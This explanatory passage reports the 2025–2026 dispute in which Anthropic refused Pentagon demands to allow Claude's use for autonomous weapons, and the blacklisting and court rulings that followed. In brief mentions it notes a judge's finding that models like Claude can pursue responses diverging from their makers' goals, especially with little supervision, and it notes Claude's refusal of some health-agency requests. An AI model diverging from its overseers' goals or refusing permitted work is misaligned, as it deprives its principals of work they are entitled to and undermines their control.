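While diplomats argued about what the law should forbid, the American company Anthropic tried to restrict some uses of its AI model, Claude, by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, and on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well.

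In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He said that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails did not exist. But he did not oppose the weapons in principle, accepting that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and saying Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

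The Pentagon replied mainly that such decisions were not Anthropic's to make. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

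Parnell's assurance was narrower than it sounded, because American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. "Lawful" could therefore include autonomous weapons if the Pentagon changed its position. A binding treaty could change that only if the United States joined it.

Anthropic relied mostly on the danger of mistakes. The campaigners of 2013 had made a similar argument, and both arguments lose force as the software improves. Amodei's January essay also warned that too few people might control a drone army, which is a reason for limits even if the weapons work perfectly. The danger from a machine's own goals played a smaller part. Judge Rita Lin listed among the undisputed facts that models like Claude can produce responses that diverge from their makers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. But Anthropic's public case against autonomous weapons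 rested on reliability and oversight, and it did not claim that Claude might rebel.

The Pentagon also feared losing control, in its case to a supplier's restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the appeals court in Washington accepted this argument, citing the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail. Lin had found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems and could enforce its terms only as a contract. Anthropic therefore could not have switched the model off during an operation. A model can still refuse a task because of its training or built-in safeguards, and the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from a US health agency in 2025. A commander would have reason to worry about such refusals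 in a weapon, though they are a different problem from contract restrictions.

On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a risk to the military supply chain under two laws. Lin struck down one designation in August, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority saw balancing the risks of new technology as the defense secretary's responsibility.

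By then the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had not reconciled its demand for lethal autonomous weapons with America's commitment to use military AI in line with international law, as Vincent reported in a later article. The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it.
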